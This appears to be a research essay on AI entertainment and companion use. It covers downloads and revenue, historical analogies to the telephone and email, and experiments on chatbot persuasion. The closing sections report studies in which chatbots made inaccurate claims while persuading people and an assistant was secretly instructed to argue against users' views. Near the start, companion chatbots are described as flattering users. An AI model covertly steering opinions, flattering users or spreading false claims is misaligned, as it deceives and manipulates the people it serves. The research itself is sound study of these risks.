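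There is some reason to suspect that companion chatbots flatter their users. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 15% said it sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center. But these figures include only users who noticed the problem. Users who have picked up a false belief from a chatbot will usually think they have learned something, and will say no if a pollster asks whether it agrees with them too much.

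## Downloads, hours and revenue

Surveys and message logs describe people who already use chatbots, but they can't show what brought those people to AI or whether entertainment use generates revenue. Sign-ups, downloads and company accounts help with both questions. The figures require caution because app-analytics firms estimate most of them from partial data, and the rest come from companies and investors who benefit from large numbers.

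### Pictures and sign-ups

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a new image generator, and two days later it began releasing it to everyone else. People turned family photographs into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and the fad was especially big in India. Orosz (2025) interviewed two of OpenAI's engineering leaders for *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* and reported 100 million new users in the first week. A million of them joined in a single hour on March 31, compared with the five days ChatGPT took to reach a million users when it first came out.

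Like the outside forecasters who failed to predict the demand, OpenAI's engineers underestimated it. They had planned for something like the response to their previous image tool, in October 2023, and had to spend several days and nights rebuilding the system so that free users' requests could wait in a queue. Sulman Choudhry, ChatGPT's head of engineering, told Orosz that the launch was "orders of magnitude larger than anything we've seen so far".

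The 100 million figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) reports that over 130 million people made images that week, but does not separate new users from existing ones. Nelson, in *Image Model Updates Drive 6.5x More AI App Downloads*, published by the analytics firm Appfigures, estimates that the launch brought 12 million more downloads than usual over 28 days. Many people use ChatGPT in a browser and never install the app, which could explain much of the gap. TechSpot (2025) noted that OpenAI also relaxed some of its limits on what the generator would draw, so the new technology may not be the only reason for the increase.

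OpenAI has also not published how many of the newcomers stayed. According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), ChatGPT's weekly users rose from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August. If all 100 million newcomers had become weekly users, they would account for about a quarter of that growth. Orosz lists newcomers "hanging around" among the engineers' problems, which suggests that many did more than make one picture and leave.

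Google had a similar success with Nano Banana, an image editor that it released on August 26, 2025. People used it to turn themselves into toy figurines, a craze that began in Thailand. By September 9 the Gemini app had 23 million new users, according to 9to5Google's *Google Gemini is the top free iPhone app*. Google's figures for monthly users make it possible to compare this period with others:

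| Period | Gemini's monthly users | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 90 million to 350 million | 52 million |
| March to July 2025 | 350 million to 450 million | 25 million |
| July to October 2025 (Nano Banana) | 450 million to 650 million | 67 million |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 650 million to 750 million | about 30 million |
| February to July 2026 | 750 million to 950 million | 40 million |

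Gemini grew fastest in the months around Nano Banana's release, but it had grown almost as fast the winter before. 9to5Google (2025) reported the early figures from court documents, and the latest come from The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026).

There is better evidence that Gemini's newcomers stayed. Monthly users kept rising after the craze, and Pichai (2025), Google's chief executive, said that queries had tripled since the second quarter. Woodward, a Google executive, told Business Insider that many of the people who came for pictures went on to use Gemini for other tasks, according to Briefly's *Google Gemini exec says Nano Banana made its app a hit*. He had an interest in saying so, and Google has not published figures that would confirm it. Google was also improving the chatbot. When engagement rose again that winter, Alphabet's *2025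 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) linked the increase to Gemini 3, a new general model.

### What became of Sora

OpenAI's Sora app, released at the end of September 2025, was almost entirely for entertainment. Users made short videos, added themselves to them and remixed each other's. The app topped the US App Store while still invitation-only, and it reportedly reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

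Sora's downloads peaked in November at over three million and had fallen to about 1.1 million by February, according to International Business Times UK (2026). Falling downloads don't prove that users left, since an app can keep its existing users while attracting few new ones, but spending was also falling, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months* puts revenue from in-app purchases at roughly $2.1 million. ChatGPT took in $3.4 billion that way in 2025, which on average is about $2.1 million every five and a half hours.

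On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app was using a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Disney, which had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, withdrew from the deal.

Sora's failure suggests that a feed of other people's AI videos was not enough to keep people coming back, at least not at a price that covered the computing costs. It doesn't show that people dislike making AI videos, since they had made 230 million with Google's Veo 3 by October 2025.

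### Starting and staying

Nelson calculates that image and video releases brought 6.5 times as many extra downloads as ordinary model releases. But he leaves out R1, a text-based reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which brought 28 million extra downloads, more than any image tool in his comparison. He reasonably argues that R1 was a news event and not a typical release, but the Ghibli pictures were a news event too. Pictures seem to be a reliable way to attract people to AI, though not the only one.

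A surge in sign-ups can have little effect on a service's long-run size. Suppose a service gains 10 million users a month and loses 20% of its users each month. It will settle at 50 million users, where departures equal arrivals (20% × 50 million = 10 million). If a craze then brings in another 100 million people who leave at the same rate, only about 7 million of them will remain after a year (100 million × 0.8¹²). Cutting the monthly loss to 10%, by contrast, would eventually double the service to 100 million users.

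People seem to keep using general assistants mostly for practical reasons. In Epoch AI's poll, 58% of people who had used AI in the past week had looked up information with it. Writing help came next at 32%, then advice at 30%, while 17% had used it for multimedia and 16% for self-expression. Epoch AI concludes that most people treat these products as a search engine and writing aid rather than a virtual companion. Fun may still have drawn them in at first, because Epoch AI asked what they did in the past week, not why they signed up.

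The evidence from image tools supports a narrow version of the complaint about forecasters. A forecaster who predicted adoption from how well AI does useful work would have missed when people joined, and perhaps who joined, since Woodward said Nano Banana brought in more women and young adults. That forecaster would have been closer to right about what people did after joining.

### The companion market

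*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) uses data from early 2025 to estimate companionship use across 110 platforms, seven of them general assistants. Its estimate is between 1.1 billion and 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide. Most of this total depends on a guess that between 3.4% and 39.8% of the use of general assistants is for company. The lower share appears to count some conversations twice, because it adds Anthropic's figure for companionship and role-play to Anthropic's figure for emotional conversations, which already includes them. The higher share includes small talk.

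The arithmetic also seems wrong at the lower end. Qian and colleagues put 39.8% of visits to general assistants at 1.9 billion, so 3.4% should be about 160 million, but they give 805 million.

Their figures for products built for companionship are more useful. Websites that combine friendship, romance and practical help, such as Character.AI, had about 13 million visitors a month, who came 16 times each. Romantic and sexual sites had more visitors, 29 million, but they came only three times each. Together, the two kinds of site had (13 × 16) + (29 × 3) = 295 million visits a month.

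Sensor Tower (2026), another analytics firm, counted more than 67 billion visits to generative AI websites in the first quarter of 2026, up 28% in a year. That implies about 52 billion visits in the quarter that Qian and colleagues studied. Companion sites would have received a little under 2% of those. The true share of companion products could be higher, because their scan relied on a free trial of a web analytics service and covered few phone apps.

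Time per user varies just as widely. At six minutes a visit, the average user spends 96 minutes a month on a mixed companion site and 15 minutes on a romantic or sexual one. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) gives about 215 minutes a month for ChatGPT. The methods differ, but these averages don't support the idea that the typical visitor spends more time on a companion site than on an assistant. A small group of users could still be spending hours on companion sites every day, and that is the group that matters for dependence.

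Revenue is the weakest part of the scan. Qian and colleagues found revenue figures for only a fifth of the companies with mixed products and 4.2% of those with romantic ones. They also attributed 17.65% of Snapchat's revenue to companionship, because roughly that share of its users had talked to its built-in chatbot. Snapchat's owner had revenue of about $5.4 billion in 2024. Counting Snapchat this way could therefore add about $950 million to the total, mostly from ads shown to people who were sending photos to friends.

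### What companion apps earn

Figures for individual companies are more informative. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025, according to The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging*. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Character.AI's revenue was running at $30 million a year in July 2025.

The most detailed figures come from a draft prospectus that MiniMax, a Chinese developer of AI models, published before selling shares in Hong Kong. Its companion app, Talkie (Xingye in China), brought in $19.5 million in 2024, or 63.7% of the company's revenue. In the first nine months of 2025 the app brought in $18.8 million from an average of 20 million monthly users, but its share of revenue fell to 35.1% as other products grew. Hailuo AI, MiniMax's tool for making pictures and videos, earned nearly as much from fewer than a third as many users.

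| Product | Users | Revenue, as a yearly rate | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, July 2025 | 20 million monthly | $30 million | $1.50 |
| Talkie/Xingye, January to September 2025 | 20 million monthly | $25 million | $1.25 |
| Hailuo AI, January to September 2025 | 5.6 million monthly | $23 million | $4.10 |
| ChatGPT consumer subscriptions, July 2025 | 700 million weekly | At least $8.4 billion | At least $12 |

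The last row is Epoch AI's calculation, based on the number of subscribers. ChatGPT's revenue per *monthly* user would be lower, since more people use it in a month than in a week, but it would still be several times what the companion apps earn.

Companion apps also depend more on advertising. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a ranking by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that essentially all AI revenue has come from subscriptions and usage charges. About 60% of Talkie's revenue came from advertisements. A user who pays $10 a month brings in the same amount whether she talks for an hour or a hundred, and costs more to serve the longer she talks. Advertisers pay for each view or click, so a company that depends on advertising has a stronger reason to prolong the conversation.

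Figures for 2026 are mixed. AppGoblin's *Character AI*, a page of rough estimates, shows installs of Character.AI's iPhone app declining in August and puts the app's monthly users at 2.6 million. But *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a Chinese trade article about AI apps abroad, puts Talkie above 30 million monthly users in July. It also reports that companion and character apps made up more than half of a list of the fastest-growing AI apps. One of them, Dootchi, passed four million downloads within three months of its release. Users may be switching between companion apps more than they are giving them up. Rankings will be a poorer guide to demand from now on, because Moore has begun to exclude products designed mainly for sexual use. Moore warns that this doesn't mean demand for them has fallen.

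Companionship brings in much less revenue than selling AI to companies and programmers. At MiniMax, developers and business customers provided 63.4% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 30.3% a year earlier, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). They paid $73.9 million, eight times as much as a year earlier. The company no longer reports Talkie's revenue separately.

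### Games

People spend far more on games than on AI apps. According to TechSpot (2026), mobile games alone took in $81.8 billion in 2025, about 24 times as much as ChatGPT's app. Mobile game revenue grew by only 1%, so AI characters can't yet have added much to it.

Studios have released some game characters that use language models. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who answered players aloud, using a language model and a synthetic copy of the actor James Earl Jones's voice. Players gathered to talk to him and soon got him to swear, which Epic had to fix. The American actors' union filed a complaint alleging that Epic had replaced performers' work without bargaining over it. Studios avoid both problems when they write all the dialogue in advance.

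Cost is another obstacle, and Kokotajlo blamed it for his missed forecast of an AI friend that plays alongside you. Suppose a studio keeps $40 from each copy of a game, and an hour of spoken conversation with its characters costs 10 cents to generate. A player who talks to them for 50 hours costs the studio $5, but one who talks for 1,000 hours costs $100, so the studio loses money on its most devoted players. A subscription would solve this, and so would a smaller model that runs on the player's own machine, though that model would compete with the graphics for the same chip. Game characters also need to reply faster than chatbots, because a three-second delay that is acceptable in a chat would spoil a scene where a guard answers a threat.

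Many fans use AI to talk to game characters they already know, outside the games themselves. Qian and colleagues found that half of the ten most popular characters on Character.AI, including the top four, came from existing games and anime.

### From leisure to capability

Forecasts of AI capabilities need to include leisure use only if it helps pay for computing, supplies useful training data or changes what laboratories build.

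Revenue from MiniMax's companion app, Talkie, could not have paid for the company's coding and reasoning models, although MiniMax looks like the strongest example of companionship funding AI development. The app provided most of the company's revenue in the year before it released those models. But in the first half of 2026 MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development, while all its consumer products together brought in $42.6 million, enough to cover 14% of that spending before the cost of running the products. The company's cash came mainly from financing. Talkie may have helped to attract it, because a start-up with 200 million cumulative users is easier to sell to investors, but how much it helped is unknown.

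Consumers matter more to OpenAI, where their subscriptions made up at least 70% of revenue in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. The same subscription covers both work and entertainment, so this share doesn't show how much people pay for entertainment alone. The image generator offers a rough guide to what entertainment might be worth, since Nelson estimates that it raised spending in the app by $70 million over 28 days. At that rate, the increase would come to about $900 million a year, or 7% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $13 billion in August. The same kind of estimate for Gemini gives only $181,000, although Nano Banana brought in more downloads.

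The people who spend the most on AI also don't seem to be buying companionship. Moore reports that a tenth of American customers account for about half of consumer spending, and that these customers disproportionately buy tools for coding, productivity and creative work. Spending on leisure has therefore contributed to the largest laboratories' computing budgets, but its share is probably modest and shrinks as sales to businesses grow.

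The argument from training data is weaker still. MiniMax told investors that its users provide "valuable feedback" for improving its products, and Qian and colleagues found that 14 of 16 popular companion platforms claimed broad rights over what users write. Such conversations could plausibly teach a model to stay in character or remember a long relationship, but they seem unlikely to teach it to prove theorems or repair software, the kinds of skills most forecasts of advanced AI depend on.

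Leisure has had a clearer effect on what laboratories build, but they have recently been moving away from it. Epoch AI points out that laboratories test their models on coding, science and mathematics, although most users want to look something up. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave up Sora and turned to business products when computing power ran short. According to Briefly's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI kept the Sora team working on simulations of the physical world, which it hopes will help robots with practical tasks.

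## Earlier technologies whose social uses surprised their makers

Original documents show that the makers of the telephone, the phonograph and electronic mail usually knew about the social use of their technology and thought little of it. In the more familiar story, engineers built these technologies for work and the public took them up for conversation or amusement. If that story is true and typical, AI forecasters could have predicted, even without knowing anything about language models, that people would befriend chatbots.

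### The telephone

Alexander Graham Bell introduced the telephone in 1876. Its promoters saw it as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed that people would use it the same way, for short and important messages. Fischer (1990), in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, argues that customers alone made the telephone a way to socialize, despite resistance from the industry.

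Telephone companies worked hard to find serious uses for the telephone. *Why Social Media Is Like The Telephone Circa 1915* (Rourke, 2009) quotes a 1909 advertisement, taken from one of Fischer's books, in which the Bell System boasted that it "had to invent the business uses of the telephone". Even the advertisements for home telephones were about efficiency. Some showed wealthy women ordering groceries. One from 1910 recommended the telephone for making holiday arrangements, but didn't mention using it to wish someone a happy holiday.

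Telephone companies knew that their customers were chatting. In 1909 a disapproving telephone manager surveyed calls and classed 30% of them as "idle gossip", with an average length of 7.5 minutes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016). If the other calls averaged two minutes, gossip would have taken up 62% of the time, or 225 of the 365 minutes spent on every 100 calls.

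He may have had a commercial reason. Many customers paid a flat rate for local calls, so companies had little financial reason to value long chats, which kept lines busy and earned nothing extra. A study for the city of Chicago proposed charging by use, partly to discourage "useless calls".

Fischer told WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator* that for about half a century the telephone industry told customers to be quick and get off the line. In 1923 Southwestern Bell decided that it was selling "something more vital than distance, speed or accuracy", and set out to make subscribers think of the telephone whenever they thought of distant friends. Some companies had changed their minds sooner, including a Californian firm that promised in 1911 that a farmer's wife "cannot be lonesome with the Bell Service".

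### The phonograph

Before the public could buy a phonograph, Thomas Edison predicted how people would use it. In *The Phonograph and its Future* (North American Review, 1878), he wrote that its "main utility" would be letter-writing and other dictation. A businessman would speak a letter onto a sheet of foil and post it, and his correspondent would play it back, so neither would need a clerk.

The article has a paragraph on recorded music, which Edison has a reputation for failing to foresee. He expected people to devote the phonograph "liberally" to music, and imagined a friend singing into the machine one morning to delight the guests that evening. He also predicted recorded books, talking dolls, and a clock that would tell your lover to go home at ten.

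Edison mistakenly ranked dictation first among the phonograph's uses and designed the machine accordingly. He reported that assistants could follow whole newspaper columns from a recording without losing a word. The recording lost only the quality of the voice, which he called "a non-essential in the practical application of the apparatus". A business letter can be dictated without good voice quality, but a soprano's recording needs it, as he half admitted when he discussed recording the singer Adelina Patti. A developer who tests a chatbot only for accuracy could similarly overlook the tone and memory that matter to someone who wants company.

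Ten years later, in *The Perfected Phonograph* (1888), Edison announced that his predictions "are now verified". He had listed so many uses that almost any outcome would have verified some of them. In 1892 an issue of *The Phonogram*, the phonograph companies' magazine, carried a list of musical records by bands, banjo players and singers, along with an article called "Dictators and Dictation". The companies were therefore selling music within fourteen years of Edison's predictions, while they still took dictation seriously.

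Edison had also noticed that people used the telephone to chat, but he regarded this as a defect. In 1878, two years after Bell introduced the telephone, he wrote that it was limited to "simple conversational chit-chat" and minor business because a call left no record. He proposed to fix this by attaching a phonograph.

### Mail on the ARPANET

The ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, began with four sites in 1969. ARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for it mainly so that scientists could use one another's computers and programs. In 1971 the engineer Ray Tomlinson combined a program for leaving messages on a single computer with one for copying files between computers, and sent the first network mail. His employer, Bolt Beranek and Newman, which built the network's switching computers, later called the popularity of mail the "largest single surprise"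 of the programme.

Historians disagree about whether anyone planned for email on the ARPANET. Hardy (1996) writes in *The Evolution of ARPANET email* that mail "never factored into early ARPANET plans". But Feinler and Vittal (2022), in *Email Innovation Timeline*, list a message service among five reasons the 1967 plan gave for building the network. Their source is a 1986 account by Lawrence Roberts, who led the project and by then knew how important email had become.

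Both could be nearly right if mail was on the list but nobody cared much about it. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, gives evidence for this in *Content is Not King* (2001). He cites the historian Janet Abbate, who reports that Roberts said in 1967 that messages between users were "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers".

Anyone planning the ARPANET could have studied a working mail system and read a forecast of online communities. People who shared a computer at MIT had been able to send one another mail since 1965. In April 1968, J.C.R. Licklider and Bob Taylor, who had each directed the ARPA office behind the network, published *The Computer as a Communication Device*, which described online communities and how computers could help people communicate.

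*The First Email Message* reports that the builders took almost five years to realise that mail had become the network's real purpose. The reasons seemed obvious afterwards. Bolt Beranek and Newman pointed out that letters took days and busy people were hard to reach by telephone, while network mail waited in a computer until the recipient was free. This was already true in 1969. The company also correctly predicted that network mail would "sweep the country", but by then it could extrapolate from what people were doing.

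Email is a better example of planners underrating people's desire for contact than their desire for leisure. The people who eagerly took it up were researchers, and much of what they wrote to one another was presumably about work.

### Odlyzko's argument

Odlyzko argues from cases like these that planners keep overrating content, which is more glamorous, and underrating connectivity, even though people pay more for connectivity. He uses "content" to mean material that professionals prepare for large numbers of people, such as films, newspapers and sports events, and "connectivity" to mean contact between particular people through letters, calls or email.

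His oldest evidence is from the US Post Office. In 1832 newspapers made up as much as 95% of the weight of the mail but brought in at most 15% of the revenue. A pound of letters therefore earned over a hundred times as much as a pound of newspapers: (85 ÷ 5) ÷ (15 ÷ 95) ≈ 108. Congress widened the gap by using the profits from letters to subsidise newspapers, but people did pay the high letter rates.

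Mobile phones are a more recent example. Britons sent 1.42 billion text messages in the second quarter of 2000, up from 159 million a year earlier. WAP, which delivered content to the same phones, disappointed the industry. Odlyzko thought both results should have been completely predictable.

His spending figures are less convincing as evidence of what people want at home. The US telephone industry took in $256.1 billion in 1997, about four times as much as the film industry, but businesses paid roughly two-thirds of the telephone revenue. Households spent $85.4 billion on telephone service and $133.5 billion on content.

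Odlyzko acknowledges the household figures but replies that much of the money spent on content goes to actors, writers and other creators, leaving less to help pay for a network. This is a good answer to his question of who would fund the internet, but it doesn't show that households valued contact more than entertainment.

Odlyzko also used his principle to make forecasts, so we can check how well the historical analogy worked in advance. He expected the next generation of mobile networks to encourage voice calls more than internet access, with music and video arriving much later. Messaging apps have since become very popular, as his principle would suggest. But within a decade smartphones had also made the mobile internet ordinary, and people now watch a great deal of video on them. He may be right that people value contact, but that principle wasn't enough to predict how they would use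 a particular device.

### Contact, content or neither

By Odlyzko's definitions, a companion chatbot is neither contact nor content. There is nobody at the other end, and no professional wrote its replies for a large audience. He did expect the two categories to blur, and gave the examples of answering machines and computer-written letters offering credit cards. A chatbot has some features of each:

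| | Responds to one person | Has a person at the other end | Gains value when friends join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone call | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Film | No | No | Slightly, as something to discuss |
| Companion chatbot | Yes | No | Hardly |

Characters on Character.AI are closer to content than the table suggests, because one user writes a character and many others talk to it. A general assistant that answers a question about the weather is a different case. Odlyzko excluded weather reports and airline schedules from content because people had long got them through ordinary telephone calls.

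The property in the last column affects how a technology spreads. A telephone is useless to its first subscriber. Ten subscribers can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, which is the reasoning behind Metcalfe's law, the rule that a network's value grows with the square of its membership. Odlyzko thinks the law leaves out important factors but accepts the general idea. A companion chatbot is more like a television channel in this respect, even though talking to it feels more like a telephone call. It works as well for its first user as for its millionth, so people can start using it before their friends do and stop without losing touch with anyone.

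History could also have led a forecaster to expect chatbots to fail as companions. An essay excerpted in LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012) argues that people use new media largely to enhance the relationships they already have, for example by sending pictures to a grandmother. On that view, a chatbot has little to offer because it doesn't connect users to people they already know. Another forecaster could have concluded from the same history that people love to talk, and predicted that chatbots would succeed. Neither prediction was unreasonable, so the history can't have been very useful for forecasting.

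### Social and playful uses that disappointed

Early enthusiasts, including Bell, thought broadcasting would be one of the telephone's main uses. Telefon Hirmondó, a service in Budapest, delivered content by telephone from 1893 until after the First World War, but the idea didn't catch on widely. A similar service in Newark, New Jersey, closed soon after it opened in 1911. Odlyzko presents these services as examples of planners overrating content, but they were also attempts to turn a business tool into home entertainment.

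He notes that a subscription in Budapest cost 18 forints a year and ordinary telephone service cost 150, and infers that customers would pay over eight times as much for contact. Prices alone can't establish this, because a service with eight times as many subscribers at an eighth of the price would earn just as much.

He acknowledges that radio is a counter-example to his principle. Radio began as a "wireless telegraph" between two points and became mainly a broadcast medium after about twenty years. Anyone who had expected people to prefer contact would have underestimated radio as entertainment.

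Few people bought AT&T's Picturephone service, which the company showed at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and began selling in 1970. Forecasters had thought the videophone was an obvious improvement on the telephone, since people would want to see the friends they were talking to. Video calls became ordinary decades later, once they cost almost nothing, so the forecasters were mainly wrong about the date. It is too early to say whether this is also true of forecasts about the metaverse, a shared virtual world in which people would work and socialise. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to pursue it, but the company's users still mostly meet on its older apps.

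Makers have also expected playful uses that came late or gave way to other uses. Edison wrote in 1878 that a doll able to speak, sing, cry or laugh "may be safely promised our children" for that Christmas, but his company didn't sell one until 1890. AOL started as a network for games, but by 2000 its subscribers spent most of their time online on email and chat. A forecaster who had expected AOL's customers to want fun would have correctly predicted that they wouldn't come mainly to work, but not that they would mostly write to each other.

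### Selection bias and base rates

People retell the stories of the telephone and email because the outcomes were surprising. A device that people used much as its makers intended doesn't make a good anecdote, and most failed forecasts of social use are soon forgotten. Because of this selection bias, the cases readers hear about aren't a fair sample of those that occurred.

Suppose that 100 communication technologies reached the market, and that a social use surprised the makers of 20 of them. Suppose also that writers retell 15 of those 20 stories, but only 5 of the other 80. Someone who reads all 20 retold stories will find a surprise in 75% of them, although the true rate is 20%. Adding more famous examples wouldn't correct the error, because writers would have chosen them in the same way.

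A forecaster would need a base rate, meaning the share of all new technologies whose makers missed an important social use. To estimate it, a researcher would have to choose technologies without regard to how they turned out and find out what their makers predicted at the time. Ithiel de Sola Pool did the second part for one invention in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), which Odlyzko recommends as a careful study of early predictions and what became of them. But a study of the telephone, however good, can't show how often the makers of other inventions miss such uses.

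Studies that score forecasts by whether a technology arrived on time would not supply this base rate either. Edison would score well in such a study because he predicted recorded letters, books and music, even though he misjudged which mattered most.

Classifying the cases would also take judgement. Odlyzko lists Minitel, a French online service that began in the 1980s, among those that offered inadequate or no means for people to contact each other, and he thinks this was a fatal error. Yet Minitel was famous for its chat lines, so another researcher might count it as a social success that its planners hadn't expected. With only a few dozen technologies to study, a handful of such decisions could change the base rate considerably.

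The telephone, the phonograph and ARPANET mail would also be hard to classify. None is a clear case of omission, since telephone companies saw people chatting and tried to stop them, Edison listed music among the phonograph's uses, and ARPANET's planners apparently listed messages. All three look more like misjudgments of how important a use would be. A researcher who counted only omissions might therefore exclude the best-known surprises in the history of communication.

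### How much weight the analogy can bear

This history gives forecasters good reason to ask what people will do with a technology in their free time, and to take the answer seriously even if the use looks trivial. But they can't use it to predict how many people will use chatbots for company, or when. Makers took anywhere from about five years (ARPANET mail) to several decades (the telephone) to recognise a social use.

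The analogy also fits chatbot developers less well than it fits outside forecasters. Nobody at Bell in 1876 planned to sell the telephone for gossip, but the makers of XiaoIce and Replika expected people to use them as companions and designed them for that. If this use surprised economists and AI researchers, they had ignored existing products, which is an easier mistake to avoid than failing to imagine new ones.

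Records of early use seem more informative than the makers' intentions. By 1909 a telephone manager could have learned from his own survey that customers wanted to chat, fourteen years before Southwestern Bell rewrote its advertising. Bolt Beranek and Newman made its best forecast of email after watching researchers use it. A forecaster of companion use would therefore do better to study people who already use chatbots as companions than to collect more historical examples like the telephone.

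History is an even weaker guide to influence. In 1926 the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's organisation, discussed whether the telephone would "break up home life and the old practice of visiting friends". According to Smithsonian magazine, researchers had found by the middle of the century that it didn't seem to have eroded social contact, and in some studies people with telephones wrote more letters than people without them. These findings don't show that people who worry about chatbots are also mistaken.

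The telephone connected people who could also meet in person. A woman who spends an hour on the phone with her sister may end the call with a plan to meet for lunch. She can't have lunch with a chatbot, so an hour with one will bring her closer to other people only if it encourages her to call her sister or makes her more confident when she does.

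## Experiments on persuasion and attachment

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether chatbots make their users lonelier or change their minds, if researchers randomly assign each participant a chatbot. The groups then differ only by chance in everything else. Most experiments so far have tested either whether a chatbot can change people's political opinions or whether people become attached to it, and hardly any have tested both.

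Many of the results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of a group to the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.36 moves them to the 64th.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments. In them, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, each instructed to persuade the participant of a particular position. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 9.4 points higher than those of people who had no persuasive conversation, and the difference was 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. When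 the researchers followed up a month later with people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions separately, so they could estimate how much each contributed:

| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
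| GPT-4o from March 2025 in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A reward model that picks the replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| A reward model that picks the replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Post-training, which developers do after a model has learned to predict text, mattered more than size. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The reward model in the table is a second model that predicts which of a dozen or more draft replies will do most to change the participant's mind. Adding it made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

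The most persuasive models made many factual claims. Models told to use deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them, were less persuasive than models simply told to "be as persuasive as you can". A sympathetic manner therefore seems to help little when a chatbot has nine minutes to change someone's mind about a policy.

The claims also became less accurate as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.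 Changing someone's mind with true evidence isn't manipulation, but a chatbot that mixes in false claims misleads people even if those claims don't make it more persuasive.

### Voters and campaigners

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before real elections. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. As in the United States, chatbots in Canada and Poland had more effect on people who had opposed the candidate than on existing supporters. The effect reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs and voters presumably had weaker opinions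 to begin with.

Vargiu and Nai compare this with political advertising, which probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 22 will still vote for the other candidate, so a two-point rise in support isn't a two-point rise in votes. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. That could have made them wary, although it also meant they had agreed to listen.

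Comparisons with human persuaders have produced mixed results. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), 5,267 people talked to a chatbot, watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or did neither. The chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than its human opponents, who included four world debating champions. But the debaters had to type, so they lacked the voice and presence that a video has. Beyond opinions, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour.

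### Persuasion in ordinary use

Few people outside an experiment spend nine minutes debating a policy with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own general assistant and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it for twelve weeks. The assistant behaved normally for the first four weeks. For the next eight, a randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others kept the normal version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

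Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points of support, respectively.

The hidden arguments had few chances to work. The assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that nudged people towards economics. But this rarity explains only part of the difference between hidden and open persuasion. The secret instructions raised the share of people who saw an argument against their own view by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Passing mentions are probably too short to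 have much effect. A typical hidden attempt contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

People given the secret version also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. These results may help explain why the wave of AI propaganda in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario didn't appear.

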